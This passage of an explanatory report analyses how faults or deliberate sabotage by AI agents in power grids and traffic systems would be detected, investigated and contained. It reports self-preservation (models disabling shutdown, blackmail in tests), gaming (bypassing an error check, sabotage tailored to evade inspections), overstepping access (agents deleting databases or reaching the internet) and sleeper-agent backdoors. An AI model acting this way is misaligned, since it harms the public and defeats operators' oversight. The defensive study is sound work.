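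Disabling one component works less well for systems that choose their own actions. MCAS could only move part of the plane's tail, so the Lion Air crew could stop it by cutting power to one motor. An agent with broad permissions may have several ways to reach the same result, so blocking one may not stop it if it still has the same task and other tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got around safeguards in OpenAI's simulations.

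Gradual releases also have limits. The first 68 installations of the El Dorado device were a poor test because they didn't combine the conditions that caused the flood. CrowdStrike's file would have been much easier to catch, since it crashed computers immediately. A repair agent that sets relays wrongly could pass a six-month trial at ten substations if no storm tested them. An agent that intended sabotage would also have a reason to work properly during the trial, unlike the older programs.

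Agents could also do better than older automation. MCAS could not check its sensor's reading, but an agent could compare it with the other sensor, the airspeed and the pilots' reactions, and then hand over control. At El Dorado, after the failed attempt in October, an agent could have tested the fibre line before trying again. It would be more likely to do so if its developers had rewarded it for stopping when something looked wrong, and more likely to force the device through if they had rewarded it only for finished installations.

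## How faults and sabotage would be detected

If an AI agent had forced the installation through at El Dorado, investigators would have needed to find out what was wrong with the network and whether the agent had meant to break it. These questions need different evidence. An engineer with the right test equipment can show that a relay is wrongly set without knowing why it was set that way.

The reason for the wrong setting determines what else the company should distrust afterwards. If the agent misread a table, the company can correct the table and recheck the relays that depend on it. If the agent set the relay wrongly on purpose, every job it has ever certified is suspect, including those that passed inspection. Finding the fault before looking for a culprit also helps. During the ground stop, people suspected AI before anyone had identified the device that was flooding the network.

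### Counting crashes or checking timings

Suppose a city has 200 intersections with an average of 5 crashes a year each, and an AI system quietly changes the signals so that the average rises by 20%, to 6. Assume that crashes are random and independent, so that they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and that the city knows the old rate exactly. A count that averages n then has a standard deviation of √n. After T years at N intersections, the signal, measured in standard deviations, is:

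signal = extra crashes ÷ normal variation = NT ÷ √(5NT) = √(NT ÷ 5)

A cautious analyst might wait for three standard deviations, which requires NT = 45. That takes 45 years at one intersection, or about 2.7 months across all 200.

Pooling the data gives an answer sooner, but either way 45 extra crashes must happen first. At that point the city has only about a 50% chance of seeing a convincing signal, because random variation can hide part of the rise. For a 90% chance, it would need nearly six months of data from all 200 intersections.

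Pooling also works badly if the fault affects only a few sites. If the system changed 20 of the 200 intersections, the city-wide rise would be 2%, and detecting it would take about 22 years. If analysts knew which 20 to look at, detection would take a little over two years.

Real counts often vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. Pan, Hong and Xie show this with records from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The variance of the monthly counts was about three times the predicted value for Pony AI and about twice for Waymo. After accounting for the extra variance, a decline in Waymo's disengagement rate that had looked weakly significant was indistinguishable from no change. If crashes in the city had twice the expected variance, the 2.7 months would become 5.4.

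The number of disengagements also depends on how far the cars drive. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Similarly, a 20% rise in crashes is not evidence of a bad signal plan if traffic has also grown by 20%.

Checking the system's actions can be much faster. A short program could read the yellow and all-red intervals from every controller, calculate what they should be from the standard formula, and list the differences. It could find a shortened yellow interval on the day the system set it, before anyone crashed.

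This check needs information that the AI system didn't supply. If the agent also filled in the table of road speeds and entered 25 mph for a 45 mph road, its 3.0-second yellow would look correct. The program should also read the roadside controllers instead of the central database, in case the two differ. Many of the differences it found would be old ones introduced by people, like those that the randomised trial of signal timings was designed to correct. A saved copy of the last plan that an engineer approved would show which differences were new.

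Checking traffic signals against a formula catches only the faults that the formula covers. For example, it would miss signals that change too often. A city also needs to monitor outcomes such as crashes, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about. Counting red-light violations can help too, because they reveal a change sooner than crashes do.

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single commands when an agent takes many kinds of action. Taking one pump out of service is routine, as is taking out another an hour later, but together the two actions may leave a town with low water pressure. They note that current monitors can help operators reverse such actions quickly, though it is still difficult to work out what kind of fault occurred and where.

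### Inspecting repairs

A bad repair may have no visible effect for months, so somebody has to look for it. Suppose an agent has completed 500 repairs and sabotaged 10 of them. An inspector chooses 50 at random and recognises every bad repair among them. The chance that all 10 escape the sample is:

(450 ÷ 500) × (449 ÷ 499) × … × (441 ÷ 491) ≈ 0.35

The inspector therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. With 100 checks, this rises to about 89%.

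Real inspectors miss things. If they overlook bad repairs independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one falls as follows:

| Share of bad repairs that inspectors recognise | Check of 50 | Check of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 89% |
| 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 18% | 34% |

An inspector who recognises half of the bad repairs has to check about twice as many jobs to match a perfect one. If 10 of 500 repairs are bad, a perfect check of 50 finds only one of them on average. The utility then has to decide whether that one is a stray mistake or a reason to reopen the other 450. If only one of the 500 was sabotaged, a perfect check of 50 has a 10% chance of finding it.

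These figures hold only if the agent doesn't know which jobs inspectors will check. Inspectors should therefore choose the jobs after the work is done, using a list and a random draw that the agent doesn't control. The calculation also fails if the agent tailors its sabotage to the inspection. For example, it could set relays to trip correctly at the one current inspectors always use and incorrectly at every other. Inspectors would miss these faults however many relays they checked.

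An acceptance test by an independent party can help detect faults and sabotage. The tester works from the original engineering requirement, not from the agent's report, and measures what the equipment does. The tester could apply a range of fault currents to a relay and time each response, or run a pump at full load for several hours, which would reveal a bearing without oil.

Hiring a second company doesn't guarantee an independent check if both companies use the same AI model. Suppose two checkers each recognise 80% of bad repairs. Together they recognise 96% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 80% if they miss the same bad repairs. Pan, Hong and Xie similarly argue that a stage in a chain of agents that brings no new evidence only reprocesses what the others already had, and may lose important details.

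A utility can test its inspectors by planting known faults. It might put 20 defects into equipment that isn't yet in service and mix that equipment with the ordinary jobs. If inspectors find 14 of the 20, their estimated recognition rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Over that range, a check of 100 repairs would have a 62% to 86% chance of finding at least one of the 10 sabotaged ones.

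The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a capable saboteur might leave subtler defects. The utility also needs a reliable list of the planted faults so that it can remove them all. It can test the agent in the same way, by giving it a relay with a known defect and checking whether the agent reports it. One honest report is weak evidence, because the agent might have recognised the test, but repeated failures to report would be a good reason to take the agent off the work.

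### What the records can show

After engineers find a fault, the agent's records are usually the best place to start looking for its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the job, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

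A single bad relay could have three causes at once. The developer might have rewarded the agent for closing jobs quickly, the manual might have been out of date, and the agent might have misread the manual's units. Investigators would need the activity log, documents on the agent's training and standing instructions, and information about the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rarely hold such material because reporting is voluntary and much of the material is sensitive.

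The activity log should include the agent's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent's intentions often appear there before they show in its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing such plans can teach it to hide them. Even without such training, the written reasoning may be an explanation that the model composed afterwards.

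Records may also be so long that investigators need a model to read them, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. Capable models have sometimes misled automated checks, so operators should keep records where the system cannot alter them. Al-Refai and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among the requirements for agents in critical systems, along with traceable tool use and numbered versions of the rules the agents follow.

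Investigators may not be able to determine the cause of a failure even with complete records. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the system, but it could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. An outside investigator of a failed substation would probably have much less information.

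### Running the same job again

To test an explanation that the records suggest but don't establish, investigators can restore the situation, change one thing, and rerun the system to see whether its behaviour changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, calls this approach model forensics. The post classifies a harmful act as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

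The post describes ten cases in which alarming behaviour had, or may have had, a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism. This looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 chose blackmail in 86% of runs when its prompt told it to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the rate to 18%, so the wording had a large effect but did not account for all of the blackmail.

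The paper *Model Incrimination* used six practice environments and looked for agreement between independent experiments. In one investigation, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from China, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a change. The library already had many errors, so the new check blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

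The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When the researchers asked about the situation as though it involved someone else, the model never advised against fixing the errors, though it should sometimes have done so if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence that the model believed it was defying the user. They warned that it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of reviews.

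A utility could adapt this test to relay repairs by letting the agent choose between a quick visual inspection and a full electrical test after each job. If it chose the visual inspection mainly after bad repairs, it probably had unreported information about the defects.

Reruns can take a lot of work. If the agent spoils one job in ten, investigators need about 30 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen again. To show reliably that a change has cut the rate from 10% to 2%, they need roughly 140 attempts each with and without the change. They also need the same version of the model, the full message history and a copy of the agent's files as they were at the time. If the agent had consulted a live weather service or exchanged messages with a crew, investigators would need to simulate those too.

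### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model itself, by questioning it at length or by studying the internal activity that produces its answers. They can test these methods, too, by planting faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't admit to when asked directly. Because the researchers know which behaviour each model has, they can measure whether an examination finds it. But a method that finds a loyalty researchers trained into a model might not find a goal that developed unintentionally.

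*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more basic problem that it isn't clear which drives a language model has, if any, whereas people can reasonably guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety. A chatbot may also contradict itself without either statement being a reliable sign of what it believes. The most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts a stated belief. A maintenance agent is therefore easier to judge than a chatbot, because it acts. If it calculated the correct relay setting, entered a different one and certified the work as sound, that would be much stronger evidence than any answer it gave in an interview.

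The warning-shot post adds that a model may not have one consistent set of motives. One part of a network could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. In that case, there may be no clear answer to whether the system acted on purpose.

### Patterns that point to a cause

One bad repair rarely reveals much about its cause, but a collection of them may. Random errors, a bad proxy objective and sabotage would tend to leave different patterns:

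| Evidence | Random error | Bad proxy objective | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Mixed | Towards a better score | Towards whatever serves the hidden goal |
| Location | Anywhere, though more often on hard jobs | Wherever the score can improve | Where damage is useful and checks are weak |
| Job reports | Mostly honest | Honest, unless false reports also improve the score | False or incomplete |
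| Rerun that mentions an inspector | Little change | Less error if inspection affects the score | Less error |
| Rerun with a different target | Little change | Errors change direction or stop | Little change |

The traffic controller that minimises delay would always err by making yellow lights too short. If errors were random and equally likely to go either way, ten of them would all be too short about once in a thousand times. Ten short yellows would therefore be good evidence against random error, but they wouldn't prove that the objective was at fault, because a units mistake could also shorten every yellow. An engineer could distinguish the two by checking whether the errors match a mistaken conversion or occur where shorter yellows save time.

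The location of faults can mislead in a similar way. If all ten bad relays are at substations that nobody inspects, the agent might have chosen those sites, or inspectors might have found and corrected the faults everywhere else. To tell which happened, investigators should compare the relays as the agent first left them, before any corrections. They should also decide in advance which patterns would count as evidence of sabotage, because someone who checks fifty features of ten relays will probably find a strange coincidence.

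An agent that sabotaged jobs at random would leave no such pattern, and the error-incoherence measure from Hägele and colleagues couldn't expose it either. Sabotage can also look like the pursuit of a proxy objective. An agent might certify a bad relay to get credit for a completed job or to make the relay fail, and the false certificate would be the same either way. Changing how the utility credits jobs might reveal which motive the agent had, but only if the agent was still available and didn't recognise the change as a test.

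*Propensity Inference* (2026) extends the idea of changing one condition at a time by varying 12 features of a model's situation. Some are strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and others are not, such as an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour. If bad repairs became more common only when the agent learned it would be replaced, a hidden goal would be more plausible. The paper calls the behaviour "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned" because explanations other than misalignment often fit it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the work, also notes that seemingly worrying behaviour is often compatible with a harmless explanation.

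Investigators should therefore start out sceptical, but this makes real sabotage hard to prove. If they believe that one bad repair in 1,000 is sabotage, and they find evidence that is 50 times as likely under sabotage as under honest error, the probability of sabotage is still just under 5%. Reaching even odds would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely under sabotage. But even a 5% chance that a saboteur has worked on hundreds of substations is ample reason for a utility to recheck them.

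### Who has to report what

Utilities can learn from each other's failures only if they hear about them. Under most current rules, whether a failure must be reported depends on either who built the AI or how large the effect was.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the infrastructure category |
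| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| US electricity rules | The grid company | Effects such as the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| US aviation rules | The aircraft's operator | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately |

The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts changes to log files as such an alteration. This restriction would help preserve what investigators need for a rerun.

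The draft's interpretation of "irreversible" is strict, and its examples include contaminated water, records that nobody can restore, and a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ended the next day and destroyed no equipment might therefore fall outside the infrastructure category, although a death during it could still require a report. If nobody knows after two days whether the damage is permanent, the provider should file an initial report.

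To limit overlap with other European laws, the Act requires some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties to use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. Yet the draft guidance treats some infrastructure incidents reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as serious incidents under the AI Act, and it isn't obvious how the two fit together in practice. The European Commission expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, and it is unclear what this means for reporting in the meantime.

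A general-purpose agent that writes signal timings may not count as a high-risk system. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty under Article 55 for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They can do so only if someone tells them their model was involved.

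California's law has a similar gap because it puts the duty to report incidents on the developer, not on the city or utility that used the model. The reportable incidents that Goodwin lists include harmful loss of control and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception category is promising because it can apply before anyone is hurt. But the imagined repair agent deceived the power company, and the agent's developer might not know.

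Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's text. The office will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. If one waterworks fails, another that uses the same AI model might therefore wait a year for a warning, and the warning wouldn't name the model.

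The older electricity and aviation rules have the advantage that an operator must report a large enough event whatever caused it, even if it doesn't know AI was involved. After a fault, American grid companies must also review how important protective equipment operated, which could expose a wrongly set relay. In aviation, pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report near misses through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Investigators use a standard scheme, which Ezell and colleagues describe, to trace an error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. An equivalent for AI agents would need to preserve their logs as well as people's accounts.

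Reports can also arrive too late. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that emergency responders may need information about a dangerous AI system within hours or minutes, while the AI Act allows 2 to 15 days for reporting. If ten waterworks share a faulty update, a report on the second day might arrive after all ten have installed it.

### What would still go unnoticed

Some failures would escape all of these methods. A wrong relay setting that the acceptance test doesn't cover causes no outage until a storm, breaks no written rule, and triggers no incident report. A city that has always used AI to run its signals has no earlier crash rate to compare with. If the timing formula is also wrong for local drivers, checking the timings against it will find no error even though people keep crashing.

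Work that the agent never orders is easy to miss. A random sample of 500 finished repairs can't include a pump whose repair was never ordered. To find that pump, someone needs an independent list of all the equipment and when each piece is due for service.

Evidence also disappears over time. If a storm exposes a bad relay setting three years after an agent's repair, the utility may have replaced the agent several times and deleted its old logs. Engineers could still find and correct the setting, but without the original model to rerun, they might never learn whether the agent had chosen it deliberately.

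## How such failures would be prevented and contained

A power company may never learn why an agent set a relay wrongly, so it has good reason to prefer safeguards that work whatever the cause. It can put most of them in place before the agent starts work.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Stix and colleagues propose that anyone deploying an AI system should first specify what job it will do and in what surroundings, what means it will have of affecting the world (such as email, the internet or control of a machine), and which actions it may take with those means. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system escape human control and how strong those abilities would have to be, but an operator can already decide whether to give an agent internet access without settling that dispute.

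How dangerous an AI system is depends as much on its task as on its surroundings. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues consider a use high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and the trouble would probably spread because the surroundings are complex and leave little time to respond. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

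Substation maintenance is high-stakes by this test. Suppose a power company wants an agent to maintain 4,000 relays in 400 substations by planning the jobs, entering relay settings over a data link and directing the crews who do the physical work. For each way the agent could act, the company asks whether the job requires it and what else it would let the agent do. The company then sets the narrowest permissions that still let the agent do the job.

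| Means of action | What the job needs | What else it would allow | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Reading histories and filing reports | Erasing the evidence of a bad repair | The agent can add entries but can't change or delete them |
| Relay settings | Setting the relay named in the work order | Weakening protection across the grid | One relay at a time, within an approved range, and only while it is out of service |
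| Circuit breakers | Isolating equipment before a crew touches it | Blacking out a town | No direct control; the agent asks the control room |
| Messages to crews | Sending instructions | Talking a crew into skipping a test | Standard forms, with a copy to a supervisor |
| The internet | Looking up manuals | Contacting outsiders or downloading software | No access; engineers supply the manuals |

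The last row follows Apollo's worked example, an assistant that manages an email inbox. The assistant loses internet access because it doesn't need the internet to answer messages. It may archive messages but not delete them, because archiving tidies the inbox just as well and the user can reverse it.

Limiting how fast an agent can act also helps. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends rate limiters, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time. An agent that misread a table of settings might reset all 4,000 relays overnight, but with a cap of 20 a day, it would have reset only 140 by the time an inspector noticed a week later.

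Most of the evidence that narrow permissions prevent damage comes from incidents in which agents had broad ones. The agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases could do so only because their permissions allowed it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they were supposed to have no internet access. A company that runs an agent therefore has to enforce each limit with equipment or software that the agent can't change.

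Even perfectly enforced limits can't prevent all harm, because a useful agent needs some dangerous permissions. For example, an agent could choose a relay setting that is within the approved range but wrong for a particular power line. Stix and colleagues concede that limits make a system less useful, which creates pressure to relax them, and that future systems might persuade people to do so. A more ordinary danger is that an engineer gives the agent extra permissions during a storm and forgets to withdraw them. Making those permissions expire after a few hours would solve that problem.

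### Interlocks that don't depend on the AI

An interlock can block a dangerous command that the agent's permissions allow, because it responds to the state of the equipment regardless of who or what sent the command. One example is the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet. Substations commonly have an interlock that prevents anyone from closing an earthing switch (a ground connection that protects people working on the equipment) while the line is live.

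Railways provide some evidence that this works. In America, a system called positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board judge that such a system could have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, which killed about 300 people.

The Therac-20 radiotherapy machine and its successor, the Therac-25, allow a rough comparison of hardware and software safeguards, because they shared a software fault. On the Therac-20, separate hardware interlocks caught the error, and the fault did little more than blow fuses. The Therac-25 relied on software for the same protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, some of them through this fault.

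Interlocks need maintenance too, and people can neglect them for years because they rarely act. In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, stuck while the tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full. It didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

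This weakness is especially serious for the substation agent, because the protective relays it maintains are themselves interlocks, meant to limit the damage when something else fails. Important power lines usually have a main relay and a backup, so the company could let the agent work on the main relays and have people maintain the backups. The agent's mistakes would then be much less likely to disable both.

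### A person who has to approve

An interlock can only block states that engineers have defined in advance, so companies also rely on people to judge unusual commands. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to divide the work. An AI system may act alone within fixed limits, which suits jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. It may act while a person watches and can step in, which Sharma and Pursiainen think is enough for predictive maintenance. It may have to wait for a person's approval, which they want before an AI system restores service after a failure. Or people may set the goals and limits and let the AI work only within them, as Sharma and Pursiainen recommend during a crisis.

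Having a supervisor watch the work is probably too weak a safeguard for relays. The supervisor can step in when a repair robot drops a tool, but a wrongly set relay gives no sign of trouble. The company would do better to require approval before any repaired relay goes back into service.

Human approval of an AI's actions is only useful if the approver sometimes refuses, and experts often defer to a machine that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

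An approver at a power company would see bad suggestions less often than these radiologists did. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will rarely see a harmful one. A person who handles 240 requests in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their responses, though they don't measure the effect.

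Approvers do better work when they have evidence that the agent didn't supply. An engineer could calculate the right setting from the line's design before seeing the agent's figure, then compare the two. This takes longer, so the company would have to reserve it for the steps that are hardest to reverse.

### Changes that undo themselves

If a bad change gets past the approver, the company may still be able to limit the damage by introducing changes in stages. Engineers make the change at a few sites first, compare those sites with the rest, and continue only if nothing gets worse. Software can do the comparison and restore the old version automatically.

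*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, reports that changes to live systems caused roughly 70% of the company's outages. That is a good reason to focus on changes, but it doesn't show how many outages are prevented by releasing them in stages. The CrowdStrike failure is more direct evidence for staged releases, because a trial on a few computers would have exposed the faulty file.

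Juniper's router software lets an engineer apply a new configuration on trial, and the router restores the old one after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. This works even if the change cuts the engineer off from the router. If an AI agent made the change, someone else should have to confirm it, because an agent that had misunderstood the job would probably confirm its own mistake.

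Reversal is less useful for errors that stay hidden. Suppose each relay has to clear a real fault about once every five years, and the company watches the agent's first 20 relays for three months. On average, only one of them will face a fault in that time, and there is a 37% chance that none will. The company could then roll out a bad setting to the other 3,980 relays without having seen how it handles a fault. It can avoid this by injecting test currents during the trial instead of waiting for a storm.

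Some actions can't be reversed. Software can restore a relay's old setting in a second, but it can't repair a transformer that burned out while the wrong setting was active.

### Backups from a different supplier

When a system fails and nobody can quickly reverse the cause, a backup can take over if it doesn't have the same flaw. Engineers often buy the backup from a different supplier for this reason. The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of flight control computer, which different companies built with different processors and software.

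An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) shows both the value and the limits of this method. They had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable by itself, but in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than if their failures had been independent. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

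AI models seem to have a similar problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one large set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, a second supplier may therefore provide less protection than the company expects.

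Two products can also share parts that the buyer doesn't see. For example, two maintenance agents with different brand names may run on the same rented model. Thapa and colleagues list the things an AI system depends on, including training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. The power company should ask its suppliers about each item on the list.

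The safest backup for an AI system may be a conventional program rather than another AI system. A program that calculates relay settings from a fixed formula can't plan a maintenance schedule or talk to a crew, but it's unlikely to make the same mistake as a language model that misreads a manual.

### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Manual operation by people is the backup that differs most from an automated system. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours even though their control systems were still damaged. The same method would work after an accident, as long as the utility still had crews who knew how to do it.

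Skills fade unevenly without practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even those who rarely did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A power company should therefore have its staff practise both operating the switches and diagnosing faults without the agent.

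The number of staff matters as much as their skill. If a crew needs two hours to reach and check a substation, 40 crews can check all 400 substations in 20 hours of work. A company that had cut its crews to 10 because the agent did most of the work would need 80 hours.

Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators preserve manual or older ways of working, but concedes that these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Redesigning a system so that it can't function at all without AI is cheaper at first but would make a failure extremely hard to handle.

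### What the limits cost

Most of these safeguards make the agent slower or more expensive, so a company that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't. The same concern applies to countries. Jackson replies that companies and countries should try to maximise the net benefit of AI, which is its benefits minus the harm from its accidents. A company that starts later but has less harmful accidents can end up with a larger net benefit.

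Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical curves in which a late starter has accident costs 5% lower than the leader's. The argument depends heavily on how large those costs are. Suppose AI brings a company $100 million a year in benefits and causes $95 million a year in accidents, for a net gain of $5 million. A rival that starts three years later with 5% lower accident costs gains $9.75 million a year, and its total gain overtakes the first company's a little over six years after the first company started. But if accidents cost the first company only $10 million a year, the rival needs more than 500 years to overtake it. The incidents reported so far have mostly cost little, so Jackson's argument is persuasive only for people who expect accidents to become much more frequent or severe.

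The argument is stronger for particular safeguards than for caution in general. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour a year checking each of the 4,000 relays, the checks cost $200,000 a year. If a blackout would cost $500 million, the checks are worthwhile as long as they reduce the yearly chance of one by at least 0.04 percentage points.

The power company would pay only part of that $500 million, however, because most of the cost falls on its customers. If its own share is $20 million, the checks save it money only if they reduce the yearly chance by 1 in 100. Jackson calls this kind of situation, in which one company's choices create a risk for others, a "security externality". A careful company may also have less reason to spend money on safeguards because a careless neighbour's failure could still harm it, which is known as a weakest-link problem. Both problems are reasons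 for regulators to require some safeguards by law.

### Why training can't replace the other safeguards

The power company could avoid much of this expense if the agent's developer could train it to be trustworthy, and training does help. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught models to consult written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time after it.

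The true improvement may be smaller, because the trained models more often wrote that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part of the drop. The 0.4% rate also may not apply to relay repairs, which are much less provocative than the tests. If it were accurate and did apply, the agent would still sabotage 16 of its 4,000 jobs each year.

Training can also fail without anyone noticing. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In one experiment, training the models against examples of their own misbehaviour taught them to hide it better. The study shows that good conduct after training is weak evidence that a hidden trigger is gone. It doesn't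 show that sabotage would arise by itself, because the researchers planted the behaviour.

Remedies for learned sabotage, such as telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, don't prevent accidents caused by an out-of-date manual or a broken sensor. An agent with no tendency to sabotage would still set a relay incorrectly if its instructions were wrong.

Training is therefore most useful as one layer among several. If training leaves 16 sabotaged jobs, approvers catch half of them, and acceptance tests catch 80% of the rest, then fewer than two remain. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an agent that had learned to behave well only when watched could get past all three for the same reason.

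### What infrastructure operators have to do

The broadest binding rules are in the EU AI Act, which treats some AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen say this category covers safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Providers must document these systems, show that they are robust and monitor them after sale. People must be able to oversee each system, and where appropriate it must have built-in limits that the system itself can't override. The Act doesn't forbid fully automatic operation.

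Separately, the operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A bad relay setting can easily go unnoticed for longer than that, so a careful power company would keep the logs for as long as the relay is in service.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2028. It's also uncertain which agents the duties will cover. An agent that enters relay settings looks like a safety component, but one that only schedules the work may not be.

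American grid companies must already check protective relays at least every six years, or every twelve for relays that monitor themselves and report faults. This requirement comes from PRC-005, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation standard, and applies whoever does the maintenance. The check includes comparing each relay's settings with its specification, so a wrong setting would pass if an AI agent had also written it into the specification.

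Aviation has a stricter binding rule. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets as about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Testing alone could not demonstrate such a rate for an AI system, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure. The rule also depends on someone recognising that a failure could be catastrophic. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the system was approved even though it relied on one sensor.

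The FAA's approach to AI is still at the planning stage and is set out in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to certify because their behaviour can change after approval. The agency intends to start with lower-risk uses and expand as it gains experience.

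The most relevant American guidance for other infrastructure operators is also voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test it, set clear responsibilities, and ensure that people can oversee it and fall back on other methods. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also suggests sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into that network.

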